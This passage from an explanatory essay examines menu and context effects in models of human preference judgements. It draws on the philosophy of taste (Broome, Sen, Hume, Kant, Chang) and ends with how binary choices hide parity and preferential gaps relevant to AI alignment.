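| On C from B | 2 | 4 |

In a pair, each sentence has just one multiplier. Both sets of multipliers give odds of 2 to 1 for A over B, 3 to 1 for B over C and 6 to 1 for A over C. On the full menu, we multiply each sentence's two multipliers. Without a menu effect, A has 2 × 6 = 12, B has 1 × 6 = 6 and C has 1 × 2 = 2, so the editor chooses A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, as Luce's axiom predicts. With a menu effect, the products are 6, 12 and 2, so the shares are 30% for A, 60% for B and 10% for C. B's share then rises from 33% against A alone to 60% when C is added.

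### Why pairs cannot reveal menu effects

The two imaginary editors have the same probability of preferring A to B, and likewise for every other pair, so no number of paired comparisons could tell them apart. Yet when choosing from the full menu, one usually picks A and the other B.

The reason is that choices between two options reveal only the ratio of two multipliers. If we double both C's effect on B and B's effect on C, the odds between B and C stay the same. But on a menu that also includes A, the products for B and C double while A's stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of any single size, not just pairs, leave these effects undetermined. In one of their examples, the same option wins 80% of choices from a menu of three but only 11% against each of the others alone.

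Luce's axiom would fill the gap, but as we saw earlier, we can't test it with verdicts on pairs. Both of our editors pass the loop test perfectly.

We need menus of at least two sizes to estimate the pushes. With three options, choices from the three pairs and the full menu are enough. With more options, choices from every pair and every menu of three are enough. Ten sentences give 45 pairs and 120 menus of three, or 3,300 choices if the editor judges each one 20 times. A hundred sentences give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 menus of three.

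The number of quantities to estimate grows as well:

| Options | One score each | Pushes and pulls | Separate scores on every menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 4,097 |
| 20 | 19 | 379 | 9,437,185 |

With three options, pushes and pulls can reproduce any set of choice probabilities, so assuming that pushes add up imposes no restriction. With ten, it reduces the number of quantities to estimate from 4,097 to 89. The assumption may sometimes be wrong. For example, one overwrought sentence might make B look restrained, and a second might add nothing. Seshadri and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the estimation error that is proportional to the number of quantities and inversely proportional to the number of choices. Going from 9 quantities to 89 therefore takes roughly ten times as many choices to get the same bound. The bound also worsens as menus grow.

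A model can use fewer numbers by giving each option two short lists, one for how it responds to other options and one for how it affects them. The push that option A gives option B is then found by multiplying each number in A's second list by the matching number in B's first list and adding the results. For a hundred sentences with two numbers in each list, this reduces 9,899 quantities to 400. When only two options are compared, this is again the blade-chest model.

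Another way is to learn from features, which also allows predictions about new options. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, train neural networks with two designs. One scores an option against each rival separately and combines the results. The other averages the whole menu into a single description, then uses that description to score each option. In a small example of the first design, option a scores 1.1 and b scores 0.8 when the third option is c, but a scores 0.7 and b scores 0.9 when it is d. These savings depend on similar options having similar effects.

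### Menu effects in real choices

Seshadri and colleagues tested their model on surveys of travel around San Francisco, with 5,029 choices of how to commute and 3,157 of how to reach a shopping centre. The data violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. The model also predicted held-out choices better than both Luce's model and a mixture of Luce models, which allows for groups of travellers with different tastes.

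This makes hidden differences between travellers a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule them out, because nobody assigned the menus at random. People without a car had fewer options, and they probably differ from car owners in other ways that affect how they travel. An apparent effect of the menu in a model could therefore be due to those differences. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give the same people different menus or assign menus at random.

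Two of the datasets that De Peuter and colleagues used come closer to this. In one, people chose from menus of three hotels, designed to produce the similarity, attraction and compromise effects. In the other, each person saw many sets of three rental properties and ranked the properties in each set by value. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the choices people made. "Linear context" is Tomlinson and Benson's model, and "noisy comparison" combines that model with De Peuter and colleagues' own.

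| Choices | Bradley-Terry | Salient features | Linear context | Noisy comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 99,147 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,345 |
| Voting districts (pairs) | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,276 |

The best model improves on Bradley-Terry by 2% to 6% in each case. The improvement is largest for the hotels, where the researchers who collected the data were trying to produce menu effects, and smallest for the cars.

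In the noisy-comparison model, a person has a stable score for every option but knows it only vaguely. They can compare single attributes more reliably. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, and a person who is unsure how good either city is can treat that as slight evidence for London with coffee. Their choice then depends on which options are offered, even though the scores stay the same.

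These results suggest collecting verdicts on the same kind of menu the model will be used on. If the editor will always choose between two drafts, pairs are enough, because there will be no third option to affect the choice. If the editor will see three drafts at once, some of the training choices should come from menus of three, especially menus that contain near-copies or an obviously inferior version of another draft.

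## Which differences may count as context

Purposes, people, menus and answer scales can all change a verdict, and the list has no obvious end. Suppose the editor prefers A to B for a leaflet on Monday, and B to A for the same leaflet on Tuesday. We could call the editor inconsistent, or we could count the day as part of the context and accept both verdicts. If we always expand the context like this, every verdict ends up with its own. No two verdicts then conflict, but the model can't predict the next one, because its context will also be new. In the extreme version we discussed earlier, the context was simply "the preferred answer is A".

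### The emptiness objection

The philosopher John Broome raised this worry about theories of rational preference in the 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, and called it the emptiness problem. Applied to models of taste, the argument runs:

1. Verdicts conflict only if the person gave them in the same context.
2. Any two verdicts differ in some respect.
3. Any respect in which two verdicts differ may count as a difference in context.
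4. So no verdicts ever conflict (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. A model that is compatible with every possible set of verdicts predicts nothing.
6. So a context-dependent model of taste predicts nothing (from 4 and 5).

We used Premise 1 to reconcile the editor's verdicts on leaflets and ghost stories. It needs a small change for people whose answers vary at random, since they can answer differently in the same context without changing their preferences. For them, only the probabilities of their answers have to be consistent. The argument still works after this change, because we can still give each verdict its own context and say that its probability there was 1.

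Premise 2 is true, if only because the editor gives the verdicts at different times.

Premise 5 is also true, but it supports the conclusion less directly than it seems to. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, distinguish a general framework for explaining choices from a particular explanation within it. The general claim that the editor's verdicts depend on context somehow is compatible with any verdicts, but later verdicts could contradict a particular explanation, such as "The editor prefers A for leaflets and B for ghost stories, whatever the day." The objection therefore applies to people who add contexts after seeing the verdicts, not to those who commit to a list beforehand.

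Models without context face the same problem, as Dietrich and List show. If we treat "A when offered with B" and "A when offered with B and C" as different options, each option appears on only one menu, so we can rank the options to match whatever the person chose from each menu. Any behaviour then fits a fixed ranking. Even the simplest theory of choice can rule out behaviour only after someone has decided what counts as the same option.

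That leaves premise 3, which allows any difference to count. Rejecting it means saying which differences don't count, and why.

### Manners and information

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) argued that we cannot determine whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One of his targets was the condition, which economists often impose, that someone who chooses an option from a large menu should also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it.

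In one of Sen's cases, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. This breaks the condition, since the guest takes an apple from the larger menu but leaves that same apple when it is the last. It also breaks regularity, so no mixture of fixed rankings over apples can explain it. The guest's behaviour is still easy to understand, because when there are two apples, taking one no longer means taking the last.

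Manners can produce a cycle even when each choice is between two options. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) gives a version in which a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, you take the small one to be polite, which completes the cycle.

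In Sen's other case, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person prefers tea to going home. If the acquaintance also offers cocaine, the person goes home. The person doesn't want the cocaine, but the offer is evidence about the host and what the afternoon will be like. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1957, in which a diner switches to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs, a sign of a capable kitchen.

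We can tell the two kinds of case apart by supplying the information separately. If the visitor already knows that the host keeps cocaine in the house, taking it off the menu shouldn't make tea attractive again. The dinner guest's case is different, because a single apple is still the last one whatever we tell the guest.

Both things can happen to our editor. Suppose a junior colleague wrote one of the drafts, and the editor, out of politeness, won't reject a colleague's only contribution. Adding a second draft by the same colleague frees the editor to reject the first. Or suppose a client sends the plain and ornate openings for a guidebook, and the editor picks the plain one. If the client's list had also included the overwrought sentence C, the editor may have inferred that the client wanted drama and picked the ornate one instead. In this second case, a record of the menu is a poor substitute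 for a record of what the editor believed about the client, since a phone call could have changed that belief without changing the menu.

Sen's cases are strong evidence against treating consistency across menus as a general requirement of reason. The explanation based on manners can still be tested, because someone who took the last apple but refused one of two would not fit it. The cases don't settle which aims and norms we may appeal to when we explain away an apparently inconsistent choice.

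### Maurice's holidays

Broome's example of this difficulty concerns a man called Maurice, who chooses between going to Rome, staying home and going mountaineering, and is only ever offered two of them. Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. This looks like a cycle, but as Mamou tells the story, Maurice has an explanation. Staying home when the alternative is mountaineering would look cowardly, and staying home when the alternative is Rome would not. There are therefore two ways of staying home, and Maurice's full ranking is:

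home (not Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (not mountaineering)

There is nothing wrong with this ranking. The trouble is that anyone can do the same with any cycle. Suppose we label every option with the alternative Maurice turned down, writing H(R) for "home when the alternative is Rome". The three verdicts become:

H(R) ≻ R(H)  R(M) ≻ M(R)  M(H) ≻ H(M)

Transitivity applies only to preferences that share an option, as A ≻ B and B ≻ C share B. Here each of the six options appears only once, so transitivity does not constrain the three verdicts, and reversing any of them would not change that.

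For transitivity to apply, something has to connect the different versions of an option. Broome proposed two ways to do it. On the *principle of individuation*, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking cowardly is not that kind of difference, H(R) and H(M) are the same outcome and Maurice's preferences really are cyclic. The *requirement of indifference* keeps the versions separate but holds that Maurice must be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. If no difference does, we get:

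H(R) ≻ R(H) ∼ R(M) ≻ M(R) ∼ M(H) ≻ H(M) ∼ H(R)

Home would then be better than itself. Under both proposals, Maurice's rationality depends on whether avoiding the appearance of cowardice is a good enough reason to care which alternative he turned down.

An editor can justifiably prefer different openings for a leaflet and a ghost story, because readers need different things from them. But an editor who reversed a verdict because it was the fortieth of the day would still be inconsistent, even if the options were described as "A, judged thirty-ninth" and "A, judged fortieth".

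### The Humean objection

Philosophers who follow David Hume will object that Broome has brought value judgements into rationality. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) defines Humeans as holding that no preference is irrational on its own, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including intransitive ones. They think rationality requires preferences to be consistent with each other but doesn't determine what is worth wanting.

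Applying Broome's principles requires judging which differences can justify a preference. Two observers might agree on everything Maurice chose and why, and still disagree about whether he is rational, because one thinks looking cowardly matters and the other thinks it trivial. Requiring Maurice to be indifferent between two evenings at home means calling a single preference irrational.

Broome accepts that description and uses it to argue against the Humean. Without some requirement of indifference, transitivity places no limit on *practical* preferences, meaning preferences between things a person could have to choose between. Maurice will never have to choose between H(R) and H(M), because each is an option only in a different choice. A Humean who refuses to criticise any preference about such pairs has to permit every pattern of practical preferences, so Broome concludes that the moderate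 Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996), which Mamou discusses, offers Humeans a way out. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home *because* he cares how that choice relates to the particular alternative of staying home. If he does, his preferences are rational, whether or not anyone else thinks the concern sensible. If he hasn't noticed the cycle, or has noticed it and doesn't care, they are irrational. One sign that he cares would be that he prefers home (not Rome) to mountaineering, even though he can never face that choice.

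Mamou replies with a second traveller, Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice. She loves skiing and prefers the mountains to home, but going to Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed. Her reason is as good as Maurice's, yet she would still prefer the mountains to home (not Rome), so she fails the test we set for him. A test that worked for everyone would have to include every version of every option. This is a fair criticism of using that one comparison to define rationality, but it is less of a problem for Dreier's more basic question of whether the person cares about the difference. We could ask Mauricette or an editor that question.

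Another possible solution is to value each option as Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does, by averaging the desirability of the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose staying home is worth 10 if it doesn't look cowardly and 0 if it does, Rome is worth 8 and mountaineering is worth 5. If Maurice thinks there is a 30% chance that staying home will look cowardly, its average value is 7. Used in every comparison, these values rank Rome above home and home above mountaineering, which removes the cycle. But they get two of Maurice's three choices wrong, because he knows that staying home will look cowardly if he turns down mountaineering but not if he turns down Rome. Mamou therefore concludes that Jeffrey's theory doesn't remove the problem of deciding which description of "home" applies.

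Mamou's own defence of the Humean is that decision theory takes a description of the options as given and assumes that the description includes everything the person cares about. Choosing the description is the job of a separate theory, which philosophers have yet to develop. On this view, Broome has shown that this separate theory is missing, not that moderate Humeanism is flawed. Even if this defence works, it doesn't help anyone building a model of taste, because they have to choose a description before they can begin.

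### Properties and motives

Dietrich and List offer a way to decide which differences count as context without judging what is worth wanting. They suppose that people see an option as a bundle of properties and attend to only some of them. They then explain someone's choices with a rule stating which properties motivate the person in each context and a single ranking of property bundles that holds in every context. The person chooses the option whose motivating properties rank highest.

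Context can change which properties an option has or which properties motivate the person. A guest whom Dietrich and List call Polite Pauline illustrates the first. She always cares about taking large fruit and, even more, about not taking the last fruit of its kind, but whether an apple is the last one depends on the basket. Chocoholic Coco illustrates the second. He takes any fruit at all until something covered in chocolate appears in the basket. The smell makes him hungry, so he starts to care about size and takes the largest fruit he can find, although the apples themselves have not changed.

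Either route can explain the editor's original verdicts:

| Route | Safety leaflet | Ghost story |
|---|---|---|
| Context changes the sentences' properties | The editor wants a sentence that suits the job, and A does | The editor wants a sentence that suits the job, and B does |
| Context changes the editor's motives | The editor wants clarity, and A is clearer | The editor wants atmosphere, and B has more |

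If the context changes the editor's motives, the result is close to the earlier models, in which a purpose alters the weight of each feature. Dietrich and List associate changing motives with framing and other lapses from ideal rationality, and changing properties with manners and principles, though they don't claim that this always holds. The editor's motives can change without any such lapse, because it isn't irrational to want clarity from a leaflet and atmosphere from a ghost story.

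Choices alone can't prove that a person's motives changed. Dietrich and List show that we can always explain the same choices with fixed motives, by including facts about the context among the things the person cares about. For example, we could say that Coco always cares about the combination of size and available chocolate, and regards all sizes as equally good when there is no chocolate. This explanation is more cumbersome and less believable, but it fits her choices equally well. To decide between explanations, Dietrich and List suggest preferring the one with fewer motivating properties and asking people what they had in mind. People may know what they were paying attention to even if they don't know why.

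The choice between routes matters because they can lead to different predictions. Suppose the editor, working on the guidebook, picks A when offered A and B, but picks B when C is also available. Perhaps the editor likes ornate sentences but never picks the most ornate one, much as Pauline leaves the last apple. Or perhaps the editor normally wants clarity, but seeing an overwrought sentence makes them want atmosphere, as long as the sentence they pick isn't overwrought itself. Now we offer A, B and a new sentence that is slightly ornate, but less so than B. The editor will pick the new sentence if they avoid the most ornate option, and A if they want clarity whenever nothing overwrought is available.

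Dietrich and List avoid the emptiness problem with two restrictions. First, the modeller must list the properties that might matter, leaving out any that could not plausibly affect the person, such as whether a yoghurt label has an odd number of letters. Second, if two contexts share all their listed properties, the person must have the same motives in both. We can't say that the editor wanted clarity on Monday and atmosphere on Tuesday unless something on the list distinguishes the two days.

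A Humean can accept both restrictions. Broome would exclude the number of letters because it can't justify a preference, whereas Dietrich and List exclude it because it is unlikely to move anyone. If a shopper did choose yoghurt by counting letters, Dietrich and List could add the property to the list.

### Testing a context on unseen verdicts

Dietrich and List compare listing the differences that count as context to choosing the variables for a regression, the standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from others. Statisticians check such choices by fitting the model to some of the data and testing how well it predicts the rest. By this standard, a variable belongs on the list only if including it improves the model's predictions of verdicts not used to fit it.

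We can apply the test to the editor's two hundred verdicts on A and B, which favoured A 95% of the time for leaflets and 10% for ghost stories. If the editor's habits stay the same, we should expect roughly these results:

| Context in the model | Old verdicts matched | New verdicts predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Purpose | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| A separate context for each verdict | 100% | 50% |

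If every verdict gets its own context, the model fits the past verdicts perfectly but predicts new ones no better than a coin toss. The harm from adding an irrelevant variable is smaller and harder to notice. With plenty of data, a useless variable that adds one parameter to the model raises the log-likelihood of the old verdicts by about a half, on average, and lowers that of an equal number of new ones by about the same amount. A better fit to the old verdicts therefore doesn't by itself show that the variable matters.

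Which verdicts we hold back also matters. If the editor judged each pair several times for each job and we hold back verdicts at random, the job number will seem to be an excellent context variable, because the model was trained on other verdicts from the same job. But the job number will be useless for the next job. To test whether a context variable captures something general, we need to hold back whole jobs or whole pairs of sentences.

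Even then, success depends on how varied the observed contexts were. Dietrich and List define a "courageous" way of predicting, which ignores any feature of the context that hasn't yet affected the person's motives. They prove that its predictions are correct if the same explanation also covers the new contexts and no further features start to matter there. If every leaflet in the data was for fluent readers of English, we can't know from the verdicts what the editor would choose for tenants still learning it. The readers' fluency can't improve predictions on data in which it never varies, even if it would be a good reason to choose the plainer sentence.

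A variable can also predict choices well without giving anyone a reason to choose. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. A model that leaves out the wording will predict these choices badly. But if only lives and deaths matter, the two descriptions refer to the same outcome, and Broome's principle would not let us treat them as different. Mamou points out that the charge of inconsistency depends on this assumption, and a test of predictions can't establish it.

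The same goes for the editor's working hours. If the editor writes leaflets in the morning and ghost stories at night, the hour predicts the verdicts as well as the purpose does. We could separate the two by asking for some leaflet verdicts at night. If the editor then prefers B, the hour belongs in any model meant to predict the editor's verdicts, but someone still has to decide whether the tenants should get the leaflet the editor prefers at night.

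## What a preference shows about which option is better

The editor may consistently prefer the ornate opening at night even if the plain one serves the tenants better. But a preference for A can still be evidence that A is better, and its strength depends on how much more likely the editor is to prefer A when A is better than when B is better. Suppose the editor picks the better opening 80% of the time, whichever one it is. If we start with even odds that A is better, the editor's preference for A raises them to 4 to 1. If a second editor who is equally reliable and judges independently also prefers A, the odds rise to 16 to 1. But if the second editor only repeats what a teacher taught them both, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

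If an editor prefers one version of a leaflet on preventing falls on the stairs, we could test the editor's reliability by handing out both versions and comparing how many readers of each one fall. A ghost story has no comparable outcome to count, so we need another way to tell whose preferences to trust, if there is a fact about which story is better.

### Practised judges

The philosopher David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) describes two common opinions that seem to conflict. One is that beauty exists only in the mind, so every feeling about it is right and arguing is pointless. The other is that some preferences are absurd. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume noticed that we call all tastes equal when two works are close in merit, but not when they are far apart.

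Hume's solution was that some people judge better than others. In a story he borrowed from *Don Quixote*, two men taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The onlookers laugh until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume called this ability to notice small ingredients delicacy. He thought a good judge also needs practice, experience comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense, and he defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of such judges.

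Comparison matters because even the crudest painting has some bright colour and some likeness to its subject, and will delight a person who has seen nothing better. Similarly, an editor who has read only leaflets might be impressed by the overwrought sentence C. Hume also recommended going over a work more than once, because florid beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. A novice's quick preference for C is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

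None of this shows that the editor was wrong to reverse the preference between leaflets and ghost stories. Hume thought that we should judge a work by how well it suits its purpose, and that a critic should adopt the position of its intended audience. He also accepted that some differences between good judges are blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty, and some people prefer simplicity while others prefer ornament. No standard can settle such preferences, although a critic who approves of only one style makes a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, some scholars think his true judges are ideal figures who would never disagree, while others take them to be real people with biases they can't escape.

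### The circularity objection

Critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version:

1. Good works are the ones that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are people with the five qualities.
3. People with the five qualities are those who approve good works.

Kivy replied that we can recognise most of the qualities of a good critic without knowing which works are good. We can observe good sense and freedom from prejudice outside art, and he thought that people with delicate emotions probably have delicate taste too. Windsor accepts the point about good sense and prejudice but not the one about delicacy. Hume recommended cultivating taste as a remedy for over-sensitive emotions, which suggests that delicate emotions and delicate taste don't reliably go together.

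Jeffrey Wieand argued that the circle affects only our ability to find good judges, not whether they exist. That is true, but it leaves us with no reason to believe they exist. James Noxon thought the circle was just how history works, because connoisseurs preserve great works and earn their reputations by appreciating them. Windsor objects that this describes how some people gained authority but doesn't show that they deserve it.

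Windsor's own reply relies on the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and still pleased them in London two thousand years later, which we can observe without consulting critics. From works that last, we can work out rough rules about what pleases and what spoils the pleasure. We can then test whether a person notices small faults and merits that the rules identify, just as finding the key confirmed the taste of leather and iron. If they do, we have some reason to trust their verdicts on new works, which are too recent for the test of time. An employer could test an editor this way on old openings before relying on their verdicts about new ones.

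This removes the circularity, but the evidence is less independent than it looks. If connoisseurs decided which books stayed in print, they influenced which ones could keep pleasing the public. The test is also slow, and its results can change. Caravaggio's reputation declined in the mid-seventeenth century and did not recover until the early twentieth.

Another worry is that we must already know what good taste is to know that these five qualities produce it. Hume thought everyone would agree on them. Windsor doubts it, because some dance music may be best appreciated by people too intoxicated to have good sense, one of the five.

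### Kant and Bourdieu

Immanuel Kant read Hume's essay in translation but took a different view of agreement in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), where he distinguished the agreeable from the beautiful. I should accept the correction that a wine I call agreeable is agreeable to me. But when I call a poem beautiful, I demand that everyone agree, even though I can't prove they should and don't expect they all will. Kant thought this demand was legitimate only if my pleasure is disinterested, that is, if it doesn't depend on wanting or using the thing. He thought such pleasure comes from a free interplay of imagination and understanding, faculties that everyone has.

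Hume would treat a lasting lack of agreement among good judges as evidence against a work. For Kant, an editor can be entitled to demand agreement even if every vote goes the other way. But he thinks people are entitled to this only when they take pleasure in something as beautiful, not when they merely find it agreeable, and a click on "A" could record either kind of pleasure.

Kant also distinguished free beauty from the beauty a thing has as an example of its kind, such as a church or a horse, and thought this distinction could settle some disagreements about beauty. Two editors may both be right if one admires sentence B simply as a sentence and the other rejects it as the opening of a leaflet.

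The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu attacked Kant's account in *Distinction* (1979), using surveys of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s. Among pieces of music, university teachers and artists tended to favour Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers tended to favour *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that upbringing and schooling instil tastes that then feel natural, and that disinterested taste is a mark of people with education and leisure. Nguyen gives the modern example of a technology start-up where the most senior designers wore Issey Miyake and their colleagues trusted them for their taste as much as for their work ethic.

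Bach could be better than Strauss even though taste is linked to class. Schooling might give people the practice and comparison that Hume required of good judges, or it might teach them which works are prestigious. Both explanations predict the same survey results. To separate them, we could show people the same sentence under a famous name and an unknown one. If their preference depends on the name, we learn little about the sentence from it. Bourdieu's findings also suggest that ten editors with the same education may provide little more evidence than one.

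### When two editors disagree

Suppose two editors, Ana and Ben, are choosing an opening for the same ghost story and the same readers. Ana says the ornate sentence is delightful, and Ben says it isn't. Philosophers of language have closely studied such disagreements, usually ones about whether something is "tasty" or "fun".

Contextualists hold that "delightful" means something like "delightful to me", so Ana's and Ben's claims can both be true. But Ben's "No, it isn't" seems to contradict Ana, whereas it would be bizarre to answer "I'm hungry" with "No, I'm not." Some contextualists reply that Ana means "delightful to people like us", which Ben can deny. Others think Ana and Ben really disagree about what to print.

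Peter Lasersohn proposed another solution in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (2005). Ana and Ben are discussing the same claim, but its truth depends on a judge as well as on the facts, so it is true with Ana as judge and false with Ben. Speakers usually take their own perspective but can adopt someone else's, as when a parent says the merry-go-round was fun, meaning fun for the child. Likewise, an editor who calls a sentence delightful may be judging on behalf of young readers.

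Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines its subject as a case in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. There is a short argument that this is impossible. If the claim is true, the person who denies it is mistaken, and if it is false, the person who believes it is. Kölbel replies that a belief is mistaken only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective.

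John MacFarlane goes further in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), arguing that a claim of taste should be judged by the standard of whoever is assessing it, even if someone else made it. On his view, if Ana later stops liking ornate prose, she should take back what she said, although she was entitled to say it at the time. Ordinary speakers may not follow this rule. Markus Kneer's *Predicates of Personal Taste* (2021) reports three experiments with over 740 participants, whose answers fitted contextualism better than MacFarlane's view.

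| View | Are Ana and Ben disputing one claim? | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | No, if each means "to me" | Both |
| Lasersohn and Kölbel | Yes | Each, from their own perspective |
| MacFarlane | Yes | Whoever shares the assessor's taste |
| Kant | Yes, if both are judging beauty | At most one, though neither can prove it |
| Hume | Yes | The one whom good judges support, or neither if the difference is blameless |

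The meaning of an average of the two editors' verdicts depends on which of these views is right. If there is one standard, Ana and Ben both apply it imperfectly, and averaging may cancel some of their errors. If each has their own standard, the average describes neither. We can't tell which is the case from their verdicts alone. There is less doubt about the safety leaflet, because if plain openings prevent more falls, an editor who thinks otherwise is wrong about the facts.

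### Better in what respect?

Ana and Ben could also be judging different qualities, such as atmosphere and pace. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. Mozart could be more creative than Michelangelo, for example, but not simply better. She calls the respect in which we compare two things the covering consideration, V, so a complete comparison has the form "X is better than Y with respect to V". V can include several qualities. "Goodness as a career", for example, may cover salary, interest, colleagues and free time.

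Many people assume that if two things are comparable with respect to V, the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, parity. Her case begins with the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. Suppose our editor needs an opening for a magazine feature on old houses, so V is how good a sentence is as an opening. A+ is the plain sentence A with one word improved.

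1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things must also be better than the other. Premise 2 is easy to satisfy, since we can choose the improvement. Premises 1 and 3 are more doubtful, because one sentence may be slightly better even if the editor can't tell which.

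Chang replies with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You taste both and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but not than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. One might object that you have forgotten how the coffee tasted by the time you drink the tea, so she uses the example of two dresses hanging side by side instead.

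The editor has similar authority over which of two sentences they like more, but not over which will hold readers' attention. Chang discusses a question of the second kind, in which an appointments committee studies two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither shows more talent. She argues that this conclusion is positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence. It is some evidence, but a careful committee can still miss a small difference, so her argument is stronger for questions about which option someone likes more than for questions about which is better.

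Even if the argument succeeds, A and B might be incomparable rather than on a par. Chang argues against this with a chain of comparisons. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each a little worse than the last in one respect, and ends with the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. A small change in one respect surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

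She restricts the argument to cases where we can trade one respect off against another. The argument fails, for instance, if one state of society counts as better than another only when someone is better off and nobody is worse off. Suppose two people's welfare is 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in the other. Neither state is better, and they are not equal. Raising the first person's welfare in the second state from 9 to 10 makes that state better than the first, so a small change can create comparability.

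### Broome's reply from vagueness

The chain resembles an old paradox. If a heap of sand is still a heap after losing any one grain, then a single grain must be a heap. The paradox arises because "heap" is vague. John Broome argues that hard comparisons are hard because "better" is vague too. On this account, A and B are a borderline case of "better", and we don't need a fourth relation to describe them.

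Suppose, for example, that A scores 8 for clarity and 4 for atmosphere, and B scores 4 for clarity and 8 for atmosphere. An opening's value is w times its clarity plus (1 − w) times its atmosphere, but "good opening" is too vague to fix w more precisely than somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55. A's value is 4 + 4w and B's is 8 − 4w, so A is better if w is above 0.5 and B is better if w is below 0.5. Neither is definitely better, because neither is better for every w in that range.

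If A's clarity is raised to 8.2, the improved sentence beats the original A at every permitted weight, but beats B only if w is above about 0.49. This is the small-improvement pattern, although each exact weight gives a complete ranking with no parity. Raising A's clarity to 9 makes it beat B at every permitted weight. In this example, Premise 1 is neither definitely true nor definitely false, so the argument can't establish that A and B stand in a fourth relation.

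Chang objects that we can settle a borderline case by stipulation, for example by deciding to call a borderline bald man bald, but if the editor stipulates that A is the better opening, whether it is better still seems an open question. Broome can answer that choosing w means choosing how much clarity matters, which people care about far more than how we use "bald". That explains why stipulation feels unsatisfying, but it also makes this vagueness seem less merely verbal.

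The two views differ about some sequences of choices. Suppose the editor gives up an improved version of B for A, and later gives up A for the original B. The editor now has a definitely worse sentence than the one they started with. Broome holds that at least one of the choices must have been wrong, even if nothing determines which. Chang holds that each choice can be rational, because people facing hard choices are free to change direction.

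### What a forced choice records

A form with only two buttons hides all these distinctions. The table below shows roughly what we should expect if the editor picks at random whenever they see no reason to favour either sentence. We also assume that the editor notices the improved word and picks A+ over A 95% of the time.

| How A and B compare | A over B | A+ over A | A+ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
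| Equally good | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| On a par | 50% | 95% | About 50% |
| Borderline | 50% | 95% | About 50% |
| One is better, but the editor can't tell which | 50% | 95% | About 50% |

We can't use the original pair alone to distinguish equality, parity, vagueness and indecision. Adding a slightly improved version of one option lets us separate equality from the other three, but not those three from each other. Savage's child preferred the better bicycle to the original but still couldn't choose between it and the pony, which fits all three. The answers of the inmates who compared rectangles also fit all three, even though two areas can't be on a par. To separate them, we would have to ask the editor more questions, and the editor might not know the answers.

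A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first two columns gives A and B the same score and A+ a higher one, so it predicts that the editor will pick A+ over B 95% of the time. A system that always prints the highest-scoring sentence would drop the ornate opening because of one better word in the plain one.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preferential gap" for a pair of options that are neither ranked nor equal, and cites experiments showing that people have such gaps. It suggests, among other things, giving each option several values instead of a single score. With separate values for clarity and atmosphere, A+ beats A because it is clearer and no less atmospheric, while B remains unranked against both. The system could then leave the choice to the editor.

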